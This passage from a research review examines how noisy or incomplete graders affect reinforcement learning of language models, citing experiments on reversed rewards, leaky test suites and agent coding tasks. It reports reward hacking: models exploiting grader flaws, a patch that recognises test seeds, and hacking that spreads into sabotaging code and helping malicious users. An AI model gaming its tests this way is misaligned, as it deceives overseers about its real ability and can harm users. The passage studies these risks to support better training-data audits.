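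Models can tolerate a lot of this noise, though how much varies by model. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. One model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a model from another family collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed.

An error that depends on what an attempt contains can do far more damage. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, a grader wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python". Only 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. When a similar error gave the reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more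 than how often the error occurs at first.

The survey's evidence comes mostly from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The survey found no training studies on graders for agents. Liu and colleagues' comparisons, published after the survey's search ended, begin to fill that gap.

### Do stronger tests produce better models?

Incomplete tests accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors aren't random, but a model may still fail to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of incomplete tests in an experiment with a preregistered main analysis. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems. In one version, the grader ran the original tests, about three per problem, and in the other it ran about 105 additional tests instead. Zhang repeated each version five times.

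After 400 steps, the model trained with the additional tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of the held-out problems than the model trained with the weaker tests. The upper confidence limit for this gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as a meaningful loss. The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, so they made the model look better without changing its ability much. The held-out problems were graded with the same kind of additional tests, which if anything favoured the model trained on them.

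Zhang's exploratory analysis suggests why the harm was small. False passes didn't become more common during training, and the untrained model had already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so the model seems to have kept making its old mistakes without learning to exploit the tests. Only 48% of the 2,821 rewarded false passes were genuinely wrong. In the rest, the additional tests were at fault, or the failure came from something other than a bug, such as a time limit.

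Liu and colleagues obtained a more worrying result with agents. They trained two models on 4,889 coding tasks whose original tests accepted a plausible wrong patch, one with those tests and the other with strengthened ones. The model trained with the strengthened tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps. The other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps, although it appeared to master more of its training tasks (40.9% compared with 29.0% by step 250). Some of that apparent mastery must have come from false passes.

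The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues used only tasks with known weak tests, while an audit before training found weaknesses in 77 of Zhang's 250 problems. Liu and colleagues also used a larger model and longer tasks that gave it more room to find partial solutions. However, most of their comparisons use one training run per version, so chance could explain part of their gap. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

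Zhang's experiment also suggests which problems to review first when time is short. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and recorded what share of those passing the original tests failed the additional ones. This share predicted which problems would later reward false passes, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false passes. The method needs a stronger set of tests for comparison, which most agent tasks lack, but a developer could write one for a sample of tasks.

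### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

False passes can be harmful even if they make little difference to a model's coding ability, because reward hacking can affect how the model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about known reward hacks and trained it in real coding environments where those hacks worked. The model learned to use the hacks and also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage code.

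Whether hacking spreads to wider misbehaviour seems to depend on how the model interprets the hack. When the researchers presented hacking as acceptable during training, the model still hacked, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Zhang points out that ordinary false passes don't involve the same element of cheating, since most come from programs that read like honest attempts. They may therefore be less dangerous, but Zhang's experiment didn't test this.

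Models can also learn to hack by imitation. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models first learned from examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. When the models were later trained by reward, two began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. An estimated 6.9% of patches were wrong in the SWE-smith runs Rajan checked, so a collection like this could carry a similar risk if enough of those patches were deliberate hacks.

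An audit of training data should therefore count deliberate test-passing separately from incomplete work. In Rajan's total, the patch that recognises the tests' random seeds and the login component that omits a security check each count as one wrong patch. The first is much closer to the behaviour that spread in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, so a developer should remove runs like it first.
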